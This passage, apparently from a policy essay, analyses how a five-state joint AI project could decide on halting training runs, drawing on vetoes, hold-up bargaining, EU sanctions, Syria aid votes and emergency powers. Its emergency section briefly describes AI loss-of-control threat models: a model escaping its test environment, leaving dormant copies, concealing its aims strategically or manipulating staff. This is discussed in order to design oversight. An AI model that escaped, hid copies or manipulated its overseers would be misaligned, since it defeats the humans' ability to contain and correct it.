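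The closest example to AI is the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human control. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the parties to move on to negotiations (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Russia and the United States were among the five that voted against.

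The parties met in Geneva from 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed. The original proposal was to "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument only presumed to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding parts. Around two in the morning, a new version still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

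The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for such treaties, so he is not neutral. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives much the same account, with two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief nonetheless called the result a significant achievement. The convention's last protocol dates from 2003.

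The supporters of a treaty made their concessions one at a time, and each probably looked better than leaving with nothing. Members of an AI project who needed D's consent for a safety standard could likewise weaken its wording until it no longer required a test. Because a weakened standard can look like progress, this failure is harder to notice than a refusal to move forward.

### What a majority can decide

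Russia had used the consensus rule to stop an earlier text on AI. Four days after the Geneva talks ended, its own draft on AI governance passed in another committee of the General Assembly, where a simple majority is enough. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and says the draft leaves out military uses and goes to the full Assembly in December.

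On EconoTimes' figures, only 43 percent of the states that took part voted in favour. The majority vote avoided deadlock but produced a text that most participants, including the country with the most advanced AI companies, did not support. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the United States can ignore this one, just as it and Russia ignored the 163 votes for negotiations on weapons. Among the five states, a majority that controlled the data centre could carry out its decisions without the minority's cooperation, which would make majority rule both more useful and more dangerous than it is at the UN.

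### Why unanimity slows a group down

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of such blockages in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Adding veto players can make change harder but never easier, and change also becomes harder as their preferences diverge.

Suppose the five states are setting a limit on the size of training runs, measured in multiples of the current model's computing power. D would like a limit of 2, E of 4, C of 5, A of 6 and B of 10, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. If the limit starts at 1, the members can raise it by consensus to at most 3, because D likes 3 exactly as much as 1. They cannot change a limit between 2 and 10, because any move takes it further from what either D or B wants. If four votes are enough, the members can raise the limit from 1 to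 as much as 7, and they are unable to change it only if it is between 4 and 6.

Under consensus, a sixth member that wanted a limit of 7 would make no difference, because 7 lies between the limits that D and B want. A sixth member that opposed any increase would immediately freeze the limit at 1. The range of views therefore matters more here than the number of members, whereas in the earlier error calculation each additional member added false alarms whatever its preferences.

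Tsebelis's theory explains why policy stays where it is. As with defaults, whether that is bad depends on the policy.

*Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013), by Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg, reports a laboratory experiment comparing unanimity with majority rule. Groups of three divided a sum of money. One person proposed a division and the others voted on it. If it failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again. In the standard theory, self-interested players agree at once under either rule, because the proposer offers just enough to win the necessary votes. In the experiment, proposals failed more often under unanimity, so groups lost more money to delay. A later experiment by the same researchers also found more delay in larger groups. Many people refused less than an equal share, and under unanimity one refusal blocked the proposal.

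Arithmetic accounts for part of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently accepts a given offer with probability 0.9. In a group of three, a proposer who needs one other vote succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one who needs both succeeds 81 percent of the time. In a group of five, the figures are above 99 percent for a majority and 66 percent for unanimity.

These experiments are good evidence about bargaining over money but weaker evidence about halts. A player who refuses an offer may get a better one in the next round, but a member that honestly fears a dangerous model gains no such advantage by refusing to proceed. The finding therefore applies most directly to the project's budget and the division of its profits. If the five states needed consensus on those, they could expect harmful delays even if they agreed about safety.

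### When standing still is safe

The war in Syria continued after a veto blocked a resolution on it, but when D blocks a scaling step, the project still has the models its members have already approved. This difference is the best reply to the paralysis objection, and it is strong as long as those models are safe to keep and the project can still look after them.

The first part may no longer hold once the model is deployed. Outsiders might discover how to make it help with cyberattacks. Doing nothing would then resemble the Council's inaction, because the harm would continue while the members argued. If withdrawing the model required consensus, B alone could prolong the harm.

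Looking after the models also takes decisions, such as approving the security budget, replacing staff who leave and paying for tests. If these need consensus, a member frustrated by a dispute over the next training run can block them too. The disputed UN sanctions on Iran had no working expert panel for much the same reason. The members should leave such decisions to a majority or to the director, and have the old budget continue until they agree on a new one, so that the guards and evaluators can keep working even during a complete deadlock over scaling.

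Halting development also requires the other members not to continue on their own. When consensus fails in Geneva, supporters of a treaty can negotiate it somewhere else, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. That is good for disarmament, because the majority there wants more restraint. In an AI project, the majority may want less restraint. If D blocks three runs in a row, A might leave and build the next model under its own rules, with nobody able to halt it. Driving A out could be more dangerous than allowing the run D refused, particularly if A takes the best engineers and 40 percent of the money. D therefore has a safety reason to save its objections for serious cases.

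### Time lost to outsiders

Even if no member leaves the project, delays can let outside developers catch up. Suppose the project plans ten scaling steps, all of them safe, and each needless halt delays it by one month. With the earlier 41 percent chance of a needless halt at each step, a rule that lets any one member stop the work delays the project by 4.1 months on average. Requiring two objections cuts the chance at each step to 8.1 percent and the average delay to 0.8 months.

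The average delay doesn't show how likely a long delay is. If halts are independent, the project loses four months or more 64 percent of the time under the single-member rule, but only about 0.6 percent of the time under the two-objection rule. Under the single-member rule, it loses six months or more 18 percent of the time. These figures assume one review of each step, so more frequent reviews would raise them. But a halt need not waste the whole month if engineers can prepare later work in the meantime.

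How much four months matters depends on the project's lead over its rivals. Current gaps between developers give a rough idea of what that lead might be. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. The table adds the one-year catch-up time that Gan uses, and assumes that rivals keep working through every halt.

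| Lead at the start | Left if any one member can halt for a month | Left if any one member can halt for two weeks | Left if a one-month halt takes two objections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | None, the project falls 1.1 months behind | 1.0 month | 2.2 months |
| 6.5 months | 2.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 12 months | 7.9 months | 10.0 months | 11.2 months |

Over ten steps, single-member halts of about three weeks each would use up a three-month lead, while two-week halts would leave a little of it. The second column of results counts only the first two weeks of each halt, so it is too favourable if other members often second a mistaken halt.

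The published gaps may overstate or understate the project's lead. Both compare released models, so they leave out any that companies have kept private. They also measure how far models with downloadable weights trail closed ones, rather than how far the nearest rival trails the leader. If that rival is another leading company with a closed model of similar quality, the project may have no lead. And a follower that learns partly by copying the leader might slow down when the leader stops, in which case a month's halt would shorten the lead by less than a month.

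Forethought would deal with this by making the lead larger. Its project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen, partly so that it could go slowly at crucial points. Members would agree to stop frontier training for AI research outside the project, and countries that refused to stop their own frontier training would lose access to AI-related trade. Forethought accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but considers this worthwhile for more control over development, including the ability to stop and start. It is worthwhile only if the members do stop when they should, because a project that gained six months and never used them would have brought the danger forward without any benefit.

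Falling behind also matters less if the outsider is careful. If a rival with equally good safety practices overtakes the five states, they lose money and influence, but the world may be no less safe. If the rival is reckless, every month of needless delay brings it closer to having the most capable system, and none of the five could halt its work. The members should estimate their lead over the least careful serious competitor and use that estimate to set how long a single member can halt the project. If the lead shrinks, shortening the halt or paying for faster tests would save time while still letting D raise an alarm alone.

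## Keeping members from halting for leverage

Any halt reduces the project's lead, so a member could call one insincerely to extract a concession from the others, which economists call hold-up. It could do this without an open threat, by citing a doubtful test result and mentioning at a separate meeting that it would like better trade terms.

### What D could charge

Suppose a halt costs A, B, C and E 10 a month each, or 40 in all, while D loses only 2. Restarting then saves the five states 42 a month. If D and the other four split this equally, each side ends up 21 better off. D saves 2 from the restart itself, so the others have to pay it another 19.

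Real bargains may be less equal, but an equal split makes it easy to see what drives the price:

price = (*H* − *c*) × *T* / 2

Here *H* is what the other members lose each month from the halt, *c* is what D loses, and *T* is the number of months the halt would otherwise last.

| Situation | Price of ending the halt |
| --- | --- |
| The halt would last a year | 228 |
| The halt would last a month | 19 |
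| The halt expires after two weeks | 9.5 |
| The same halt with one week left | 4.75 |
| One month, and two members must object | At most 9, shared by the pair |
| One month, and D must pay 12 to an outside fund | 13 |
| One month, and D must pay 12 to the other members | 7 |

If a halt needs two objections, D has to find a partner. Suppose it is E, which would lose 10 a month from a halt, as A, B and C each would. D and E would together lose 12 a month and the other three would lose 30, so splitting the gain from avoiding a halt equally would mean paying the pair 9 a month. But A, B and C need only one of the two to withdraw its objection. If D and E each ask for 4.5, the others can offer E 4 and D nothing, so the total payment should fall well below 9.

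A charge for halting reduces the price most if the money goes to the other members, because it then raises D's cost and lowers theirs. A charge of 19 a month would leave D with nothing to gain.

The concessions a member can win by halting a run do not depend on how dangerous the run is, so a member seeking them would halt whichever run the others most needed to finish on time, perhaps just before a rival's launch. If D made such halts, its honest warnings would also become less informative. In the earlier example, D's objection multiplies the odds of danger by seven. If D also halted 30 percent of the steps that did not worry it, its objection would multiply the odds by only about two.

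### Five permits for one parking lot

Several members can hold up the same run, and their demands add up. Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, asked why many Moscow shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. He argued that several parties could each keep a tenant out of a shop, but none could let one in alone. He called this an anticommons, a resource people underuse because too many of them can exclude others. It is the opposite of a commons such as an open fishery, which people overuse because nobody can exclude anyone.

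Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modeled the idea with a village parking lot. Each driver needs a green permit from one person and a red permit from another, and the two sellers set their prices separately. Suppose the lot is worth 100 to a driver when it is nearly empty, and each additional car lowers that value by 1. The paper's formulas then give the following results.

| People who must each sell a permit | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars | Total revenue |
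| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 17 | 83 | 17 | 1,389 |
| 15 | 6 | 94 | 6 | 586 |

As the number of sellers grows, each asks for less, but the total price rises. A seller who raises their price ignores the sales that the other sellers lose, so together they earn less than a single owner would.

Under consensus, a scaling step needs a permit from each of the five states. If each state asked for something in return for its consent, the project would take fewer steps and the five would have less to share. They could avoid this by agreeing on the terms together. Buchanan and Yoon assume that such deals are impractical, which is probably too pessimistic for five governments that meet regularly.

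The model also counts every empty parking space as a loss, but some scaling steps should not happen. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that environmental agencies with the power to refuse permits have prevented some harmful development as well as some that was worthwhile. They also point out that a genuine zealot may refuse any payment. Such a refusal by D would be frustrating if D were wrong about the danger. But if D lifted its halt in exchange for a trade concession, the others could reasonably doubt that it had ever feared the run.

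The losses may be hard to see. In his essay *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, in *Wealth of the Commons*, Heller writes that when too many patent owners stand in the way of a cure, innovators abandon it without advertising that they have. Similarly, an AI project's records would show the runs that a member halted, but not those that engineers never proposed because they expected a member to demand concessions.

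### How foreign powers bought Polish vetoes

The best-known historical example is the *liberum veto*, or "free veto", of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From the mid-17th century, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and cancel every law the session had passed. The rule rested on the principle that all nobles were equal, so a majority had no right to overrule any one of them.

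At first the other deputies often persuaded or frightened an objector into giving way, but this check did not last. In 1652 a deputy refused to let a session run past its legal time limit. In 1669 another ended a session before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a session collapsed before it had elected its presiding officer.

About 150 Polish-Lithuanian parliaments met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of those failures to the *liberum veto*. Only one session passed any legislation between 1734 and 1763.

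Russia and Prussia used the veto to keep their neighbour weak. They bribed deputies to block reforms, and one willing deputy was enough. Bribing one member could also be enough among the five states. D loses 2 a month during a halt, so an outside rival could offer D slightly more than that to halt and inflict a loss of 40 on the other members. A government is harder to bribe than an impoverished noble, but a rival state can offer loans, trade or military protection. Finke expects that somebody may spend resources on keeping limits on AI in place after they are no longer necessary, and a competitor outside the project would have an obvious motive to do so.

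The veto was especially destructive because one objection cancelled the whole session's work. A deputy who disliked one tax could threaten every other law, which gave him much more to bargain with. In an AI project, D's halt should stop only the run it concerns.

The Poles found ways around the veto. A parliament could declare itself a confederation, which voted by majority, and reforms in the 1760s introduced majority votes on most economic and tax matters. But foreign powers supported the conservatives who defended the veto, and it survived until the constitution of May 1791. Russia and Prussia forced through a second partition in 1793, and the state disappeared two years later. Many historians consider the veto a major cause of Poland's decline, though its powerful neighbours might have partitioned a better-governed Poland too.

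### EU sanctions on Russia

The European Union offers a current example among friendly governments. Its sanctions on Russia lapse unless all 27 members agree to renew them.

For years the EU renewed its list of sanctioned people and companies every six months. *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* (Machová, 2026) describes this short cycle as a compromise to accommodate Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. Orbán's government repeatedly used the deadlines to extract concessions, and Slovakia often added its own demands.

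The sanctions never lapsed, and the known concessions were fairly small. In January 2025 Hungary stopped blocking renewal of the wider economic sanctions after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March 2025 the EU dropped several names from the sanctions list, including the sister of the Russian-Uzbek billionaire Alisher Usmanov, and Hungary allowed the rest to remain.

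Hungary changed its government in 2026, and in June the EU renewed the economic sanctions for twelve months for the first time, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026). The problem continued, however, because Hungary had not been its only cause. Bulgaria was already blocking the next package, and a series of veto threats greatly weakened July's new round of sanctions, as Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026) reports.

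In September the EU sanctions list, which covered about 2,600 people and organisations, came up for renewal. Slovakia rejected a twelve-month extension and wanted two names removed. France backed removing the Russian oligarch Usmanov. By 12 September the ambassadors had one meeting left before the whole list lapsed (Zoria, 2026, *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov*). Latvia opposed the removals, and the members extended the deadline by a week.

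On 22 September, EU member states removed Usmanov and another billionaire, Mikhail Fridman, from the sanctions list. In return, they extended the other listings for three years, to 22 September 2029, as The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) reports. In effect, the EU gave up two listings to avoid the five renewals it would have faced in that time under the old schedule. Latvia and Estonia abstained, and all three Baltic states put both men on their national lists, according to Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026).

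Accounts differ over who obtained the removals. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) attributes the request to France and Luxembourg, while ta3's *EÚ predĺži sankcie proti Rusom o tri roky* (2026) treats Usmanov's removal as a success for Slovakia. The motives are also unclear. France reportedly cited national security, but h.ua's *ЄС продовжив персональні санкції проти РФ на 3 роки* (2026) gives an unconfirmed account that Azerbaijan would pardon French citizens in exchange. Fridman had brought a $16 billion claim against Luxembourg over his frozen assets. Other governments would find it even harder to judge why D distrusts a half-trained model than to establish why France wanted a name removed from a list.

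Nine months earlier, the EU had protected its largest measure, the freeze it placed on the Russian central bank's assets in 2022. The assets were worth about $247 billion, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). Until December 2025, renewing this freeze every six months also required every member's agreement. The EU then moved it to a treaty article meant for economic crises, which requires only a qualified majority (at least 55 percent of the states, with 65 percent of the population), as Kreilinger explains in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025).

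This changed the default as well as the threshold. The freeze no longer expires and ends only if a qualified majority amends the regulation, after Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. So when France and Slovakia held up the list in September 2026, the Russian central bank's money was not part of the bargaining.

Orbán called the change unlawful, and Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly insisted that it must not become a precedent. Kreilinger warns that governments that opposed the workaround may retaliate by vetoing other decisions that still need unanimity. If the other four states suddenly found a clause that let them override D's halt, D could still retaliate by blocking the publication of weights. The five states would do better to agree on any exceptions at the start.

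As of early December 2026, the list of names does not need renewing until 2029. The asset freeze has no expiry date, but the Commission must complete its first yearly review of it by 31 December. The economic sanctions expire on 31 July 2027, and renewing them will again take all 27 votes.

### Aid convoys into Syria

The UN Security Council's votes on aid to Syria had a worse outcome. In July 2014 the Council let UN convoys enter opposition-held areas from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's consent. The permission had an end date, so Russia and China could stop the convoys by vetoing a renewal. The Council narrowed the permission at several renewals, and it then ended.

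| Date | What happened before the decision | Crossings allowed | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2014 | Unanimous vote | Four | 180 days |
| December 2014 to December 2018 | Five renewals, with Russia and China abstaining on the last two | Four | A year each |
| January 2020 | Russia and China vetoed a longer renewal with three crossings | Two | Six months |
| July 2020 | Russia and China cast two more joint vetoes | One | A year |
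| July 2021 | Unanimous compromise | One | Six months, plus six after a UN report |
| July 2022 | Russia vetoed a one-year renewal | One | Six months |
| January 2023 | Unanimous vote | One | Six months |
| July 2023 | Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal, and its own six-month draft failed | None | Permission lapsed |

Russia wanted more of the aid to go through Damascus, which would have given its ally control over who received it. It also wanted support for rebuilding basic services and attention to the effects of Western sanctions. These demands concerned Syria, so they were closer to the subject than a demand for a trade concession would have been. Russia could also argue that operating without a government's consent should be exceptional and temporary. But more than four million people in the north-west needed aid, and the other members gave way several times because they preferred a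 smaller operation to none.

In July 2023 they refused to give way. Some aid continued through two crossings that the Syrian government had opened after an earthquake in February. The government then offered its own permission to use the main crossing, and UN convoys returned there in September after weeks of negotiation over the conditions. The aid operation survived, but on the government's terms, which was much of what Russia had wanted.

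An AI project can have training approvals expire without giving any single member this much power if four of the five states can renew them. D would then need an ally to block the renewal of a run's approval. It might well find one, since Hungary often had Slovakia's support, Slovakia had France's, and Russia had China's for three of its five vetoes on the convoys.

### When a small member needs the halt

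The power to halt for leverage can sometimes protect a member from unfair treatment. Suppose D has paid a tenth of the budget for three years when A, B and C vote to reserve the finished model for their own ministries. D cannot recover its money and may be unable to build a model alone. If D can halt the next run, the other members have a reason to treat it fairly. Supporters of the *liberum veto* similarly valued it because it prevented the king and his allies from overriding everybody else.

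Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility that a member might halt for leverage in the case of chip permissions that a single approver could block. They mention the argument that a group able to withhold its signatures could insist on fairer sharing of AI's benefits or on more safety. A small state may refuse to join a project in which it lacks this power, which would leave fewer members able to raise an alarm.

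Halting to obtain more safety is a borderline case. D might think the present run is harmless but halt it until the others fund better security for the next one. Under the definition used here, this is not leverage, because the demand concerns safety. The agreement could allow demands about the safety of the project's own work, including future runs, and rule out all others. D could abuse this by demanding a security contract that only its own companies could fulfil, so members should check who would benefit from a demand.

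Using halts to obtain fair treatment is still wasteful, because each one delays the work and makes the next warning less believable. The founders could instead protect small members directly by guaranteeing each state a minimum share of access and revenue that no majority can remove, and by letting an arbitrator order compensation if the others break that promise. Bowen and Anesi find that committees whose members hold vetoes need more generous sharing, which this guarantee would help provide. In a project with many small states, a group of them could share one right to halt, much as Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

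### Remedies and the warnings they cost

Most rules that make abuse harder also prevent some honest halts. The table estimates this loss using the same accuracy rates as earlier, 70 percent for real dangers and 10 percent for false alarms.

| Remedy | Additional assumption | Dangerous steps missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, any member can halt | | 0.24% |
| Three halts a year for each member | The danger comes after ten safe reviews that year | 0.52% |
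| Written evidence for each halt | Members cannot document a tenth of their real warnings | 0.69% |
| Two halts a year for each member | The danger comes after ten safe reviews that year | 2.7% |
| A second objection before any halt | | 3.1% |
| Reviewers reject halts that are not about safety | They wrongly reject 5 percent of real warnings | 0.4% to 5.2% |
| Reviewers decide whether the danger is real | They are as accurate as one member | 30% |

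Requiring written evidence would take little effort and would expose the crudest abuses. D would have to name the system, the result that worries it and the harm it expects. Some real warnings come from spies or from engineers who fear for their jobs, so D should be able to show such evidence to the evaluators alone. But a determined member could usually find a pretext. If ten independent tests each have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will produce an alarm, even on a safe system.

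**Limiting the number of halts** caps what a member can extract. With the earlier prices, D could collect up to 247 in a year of continuous two-week halts, but only 28.5 if it were limited to three. However, an honest member might use up its halts on false alarms. After ten reviews of safe steps, a member that started with two halts has none left 26 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a member that started with three. The project could return a halt to D if the evaluators found its concern reasonable, even if the system turned out to be safe.

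**A time limit** reduces what a member can demand for lifting a halt, in proportion to how long the halt can last. The project can still act on any warning it can check in that time, but it will miss dangers that take longer to confirm unless another member comes to share the worry. The two-week halt that needs a second member to continue, described under the restart rules, misses fewer warnings than requiring a second objection from the start, but D can still demand up to 9.5 each time.

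Making D pay the other members 9.5 for a two-week halt would reduce that price to zero, but it would also discourage honest warnings. If only D sees a warning, the chance of danger is about 0.45 percent on the earlier figures. The halt itself costs D 1. Assuming the halt would reveal any danger, D should call it if avoiding the disaster is worth more than about 220 to D. With the payment, the halt costs D 10.5, and avoiding the disaster would have to be worth about ten times as much to D.

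A refundable deposit works better if reviewers can recognise bad faith. Suppose they refund 90 percent of honest members and 10 percent of dishonest ones. An honest D then expects to lose about 2 instead of 10.5, and the payment a dishonest D can demand falls from 9.5 to about 1. Nobody knows whether reviewers could be that accurate. The review would also have to go ahead after D lifted its halt, because otherwise D could settle privately and recover the deposit. Deposits should rise with a state's share of the budget, since a sum that A would hardly notice might deter D from halting.

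**Neutral reviewers** should reject only halts that are clearly about something other than danger, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows frivolous or abusive inspection requests to be rejected. They will then probably let most real warnings through. The lower figure in the table assumes that reviewers judge each member's objection separately, and the higher figure assumes that a mistake affects every objection to the same step. If reviewers instead decide whether the danger is real, they can overrule all five members, and the project will miss almost every danger that the reviewers miss.

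**Continuing money and benefits during a halt** blocks the fewest warnings, because D can still stop the run whenever it likes. Salaries, security spending, access to approved models and the revenue from them would continue. Suppose this reduced the monthly cost of a halt from 40 to 15 for the other members and from 2 to 1 for D. The price D could get for not delaying the run by a month would fall from 19 to 7. The project could reduce it further by giving engineers other useful work during a halt.

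The members should also agree never to offer or accept anything unrelated in return for lifting a halt. This would keep D from halting the project to win concessions, and keep the others from paying D to drop a real warning. If the danger were real and D would ignore it for 19, A could pay D to stay silent for less than it would cost to fix the system. Secret deals would still be possible, so D should have to publish its reasons for lifting a halt as well as for calling one.

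For the five states, it seems worth requiring written evidence, a two-week limit, an allowance of at least three halts a year and rules that keep existing benefits flowing, even though some warnings would be lost. I would add a deposit only if these measures failed, because lone objectors are few and nobody may notice if a deposit has deterred them.

### Signs that a halt is about something else

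Reviewers and other members could look for several signs, though each can have an innocent explanation.

- D asks for something that would not make the system safer, such as a tariff cut or a larger share of the profits.
- The halt comes just before a budget vote, a summit or another deadline. (Test results can also arrive at awkward times.)
- D will not describe any result that would change its mind. A member that opposes all larger models may behave this way too, without wanting anything in return.
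- D lifts the halt after a deal, although the evaluators have found nothing new.
- D objects to runs that benefit B's companies but accepts similar runs that benefit its own.
- D continues comparable work at home while the joint run stands idle.
- A rival outside the project gains from the delay and has recently given D a loan or a contract.

One sign is weak evidence. Suppose one in five lone halts is an attempt to gain leverage, and that 60 percent of those halts have a suspicious date, compared with 20 percent of honest ones. A suspicious date then raises the chance that a halt is for leverage from 20 to 43 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 69 percent, so there is still almost a one in three chance that D is sincere. The signs should therefore prompt a closer look at D's evidence, and perhaps determine whether D gets back one of its three halts, but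 the run should stay stopped until the two weeks are over.

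## Acting fast in an emergency

Two weeks gives reviewers time to look into D's motives for a halt, but some emergencies leave the members only hours. In a few of these, stopping the training run is enough. Most others require a new step, such as cutting a system off from the internet, and under consensus one objection can block it.

### What a halt can and cannot fix

| Emergency | What halting the run achieves | What else somebody must do |
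| --- | --- | --- |
| A half-trained model tries to break out of its test environment | Removes most of the danger, if the attempt has not yet succeeded | Search for copies |
| A cheaper training method means that the cap on computing power now permits dangerous systems | Stops this run only | Lower the cap |
| Strangers use a deployed model to attack power stations | Nothing | Restrict access and repair the model |
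| Thieves copy the weights | Nothing | Change keys, trace the copies, ask other states to seize the machines |
| An outsider's AI attacks the members' networks | Nothing, and it may remove a defence | Use approved models to find and close the weak points |

A single-member halt is fast because it has to wait only for the quickest government to decide. Suppose each of the five states has an 80 percent chance of reaching a decision within six hours of a warning, independently of the others. The chance that at least one decides in time is 99.97 percent, but the chance that all five do is only 33 percent.

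Consensus can be quicker than that if members agree that an emergency proposal passes unless one of them objects within six hours. But B could still block a proposal to lower the cap if the lower cap would end a run that B wants.

### Thirty days, and then a veto

Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. In their draft, if waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the technical agency can immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

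Suppose the Director-General cuts the ceiling on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. A month later the United States wants to keep the lower ceiling and China does not. The ceiling goes back to 10²⁴, and China doesn't have to show that the danger has passed.

The clause has other gaps. Either Council member might be able to use its general veto over the agency to cancel the change on the first day, so thirty days may be only a maximum. The power covers "changes" to the limits, so the Director-General could apparently loosen them as well as tighten them. Nothing clearly prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31, which would make the Council's approval pointless.

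An alternative is to keep the tighter limit until every member agrees to lift it. The table compares the two versions for a single review after thirty days. It uses the earlier accuracy figures, so each member independently wants to keep a necessary limit 70 percent of the time and an unnecessary one 10 percent of the time.

| Who can end the emergency limit | A necessary limit stays | An unnecessary limit stays |
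| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two members, as in the draft | 49% | 1% |
| Two members, only together | 91% | 19% |
| Any one of five members | 17% | 0.001% |
| Five members, only together | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any four of five members | 97% | 8% |

The draft's version is already weak with two members and would be nearly useless with five. Reversing it fixes that but would also let one official and one government impose a lower limit on everyone for as long as that government liked. States that foresaw this would probably choose a timid Director-General or refuse to create the power. Letting any four of the five members end the limit seems the best compromise, since it would prevent B from removing the limit alone and D from keeping it alone.

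Another clause in the same draft handles urgency better. A state must normally give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval before moving AI chips, but in an emergency it can move them first and report as soon as practicable. The agency then verifies the move. This works because a chip transfer is a single act that the agency can check afterwards, whereas a new limit has to stay in force.

### Stopping first and explaining within the hour

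Governments may not be the first to see the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the United States government and would let even junior technical staff stop a training run:

1. A staff member who suspects an extreme and imminent danger tells a designated contact, who is the only other person needed to stop the run. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
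2. The staff member justifies the halt to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk.

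The President could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the data centre has no outside network connection, so the order would go through the same contact. In a joint project, D's order could then depend on an employee who answers to the host government, which is a good reason for each state to have its own representative on site.

Short halts by staff need not delay the project much. If a thousand employees each raised one false alarm every five years, and each alarm stopped the run for an hour, the project would lose about 200 hours a year. That is just over eight days, less than one two-week halt by a member state. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production lines stop the line over a safety or quality problem.

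Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power, and suggests that staff might instead request a pause from reviewers who must answer quickly. Whether that is safe depends on how fast a dangerous model could act, which nobody knows. Sabotage is a bigger worry with five governments, because D could ask one of its nationals to stop the run instead of using one of its own limited halts. The project could therefore require someone of another nationality to approve extending a halt beyond the first hour.

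The warning also has to reach people with authority. The United States created the CRITIC system in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to its top officials. In the system's first year, the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. In its exercises, the State Department now aims for delivery in under ten minutes. Five governments with different secrecy rules would probably be slower, so they should practise before the first run.

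### Deciding what counts as an emergency

A delegated power needs a trigger, and there is no agreed trigger for AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them, and prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

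Graded warning levels are one possible trigger for emergency powers. In the scale from the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, level 3 means several incidents in deployed systems with a consistent pattern, and the signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. An emergency power that began at level 5 would come too late, so the project might allow isolation and repairs at level 3 and tighter limits at level 4. The levels mostly describe deployed systems, so the members would need separate triggers for a model still in training.

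The right response also depends on whether the system is working against its operators. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, from cases where an AI deliberately undermines human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers like those in stock markets and nuclear reactors. These stop the system automatically, without anyone's approval, and operators can reset them quickly.

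For a deliberate attempt, he recommends measures that officials escalate step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A contained system might have left dormant copies on other machines, and these could start running again if officials lift containment too early. This is a reason not to give every emergency measure an expiry date. A two-week halt of a suspicious training run can reasonably end by default, because the model is still on the project's own machines. But a network cut-off imposed after an escape should not end just because thirty days have passed.

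### When the WHO acted before its committee met

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a comparable emergency power and recently used it in a new way. Normally, a committee of outside experts first advises the Director-General on whether an outbreak is an international emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes that critics have often questioned how this committee works.

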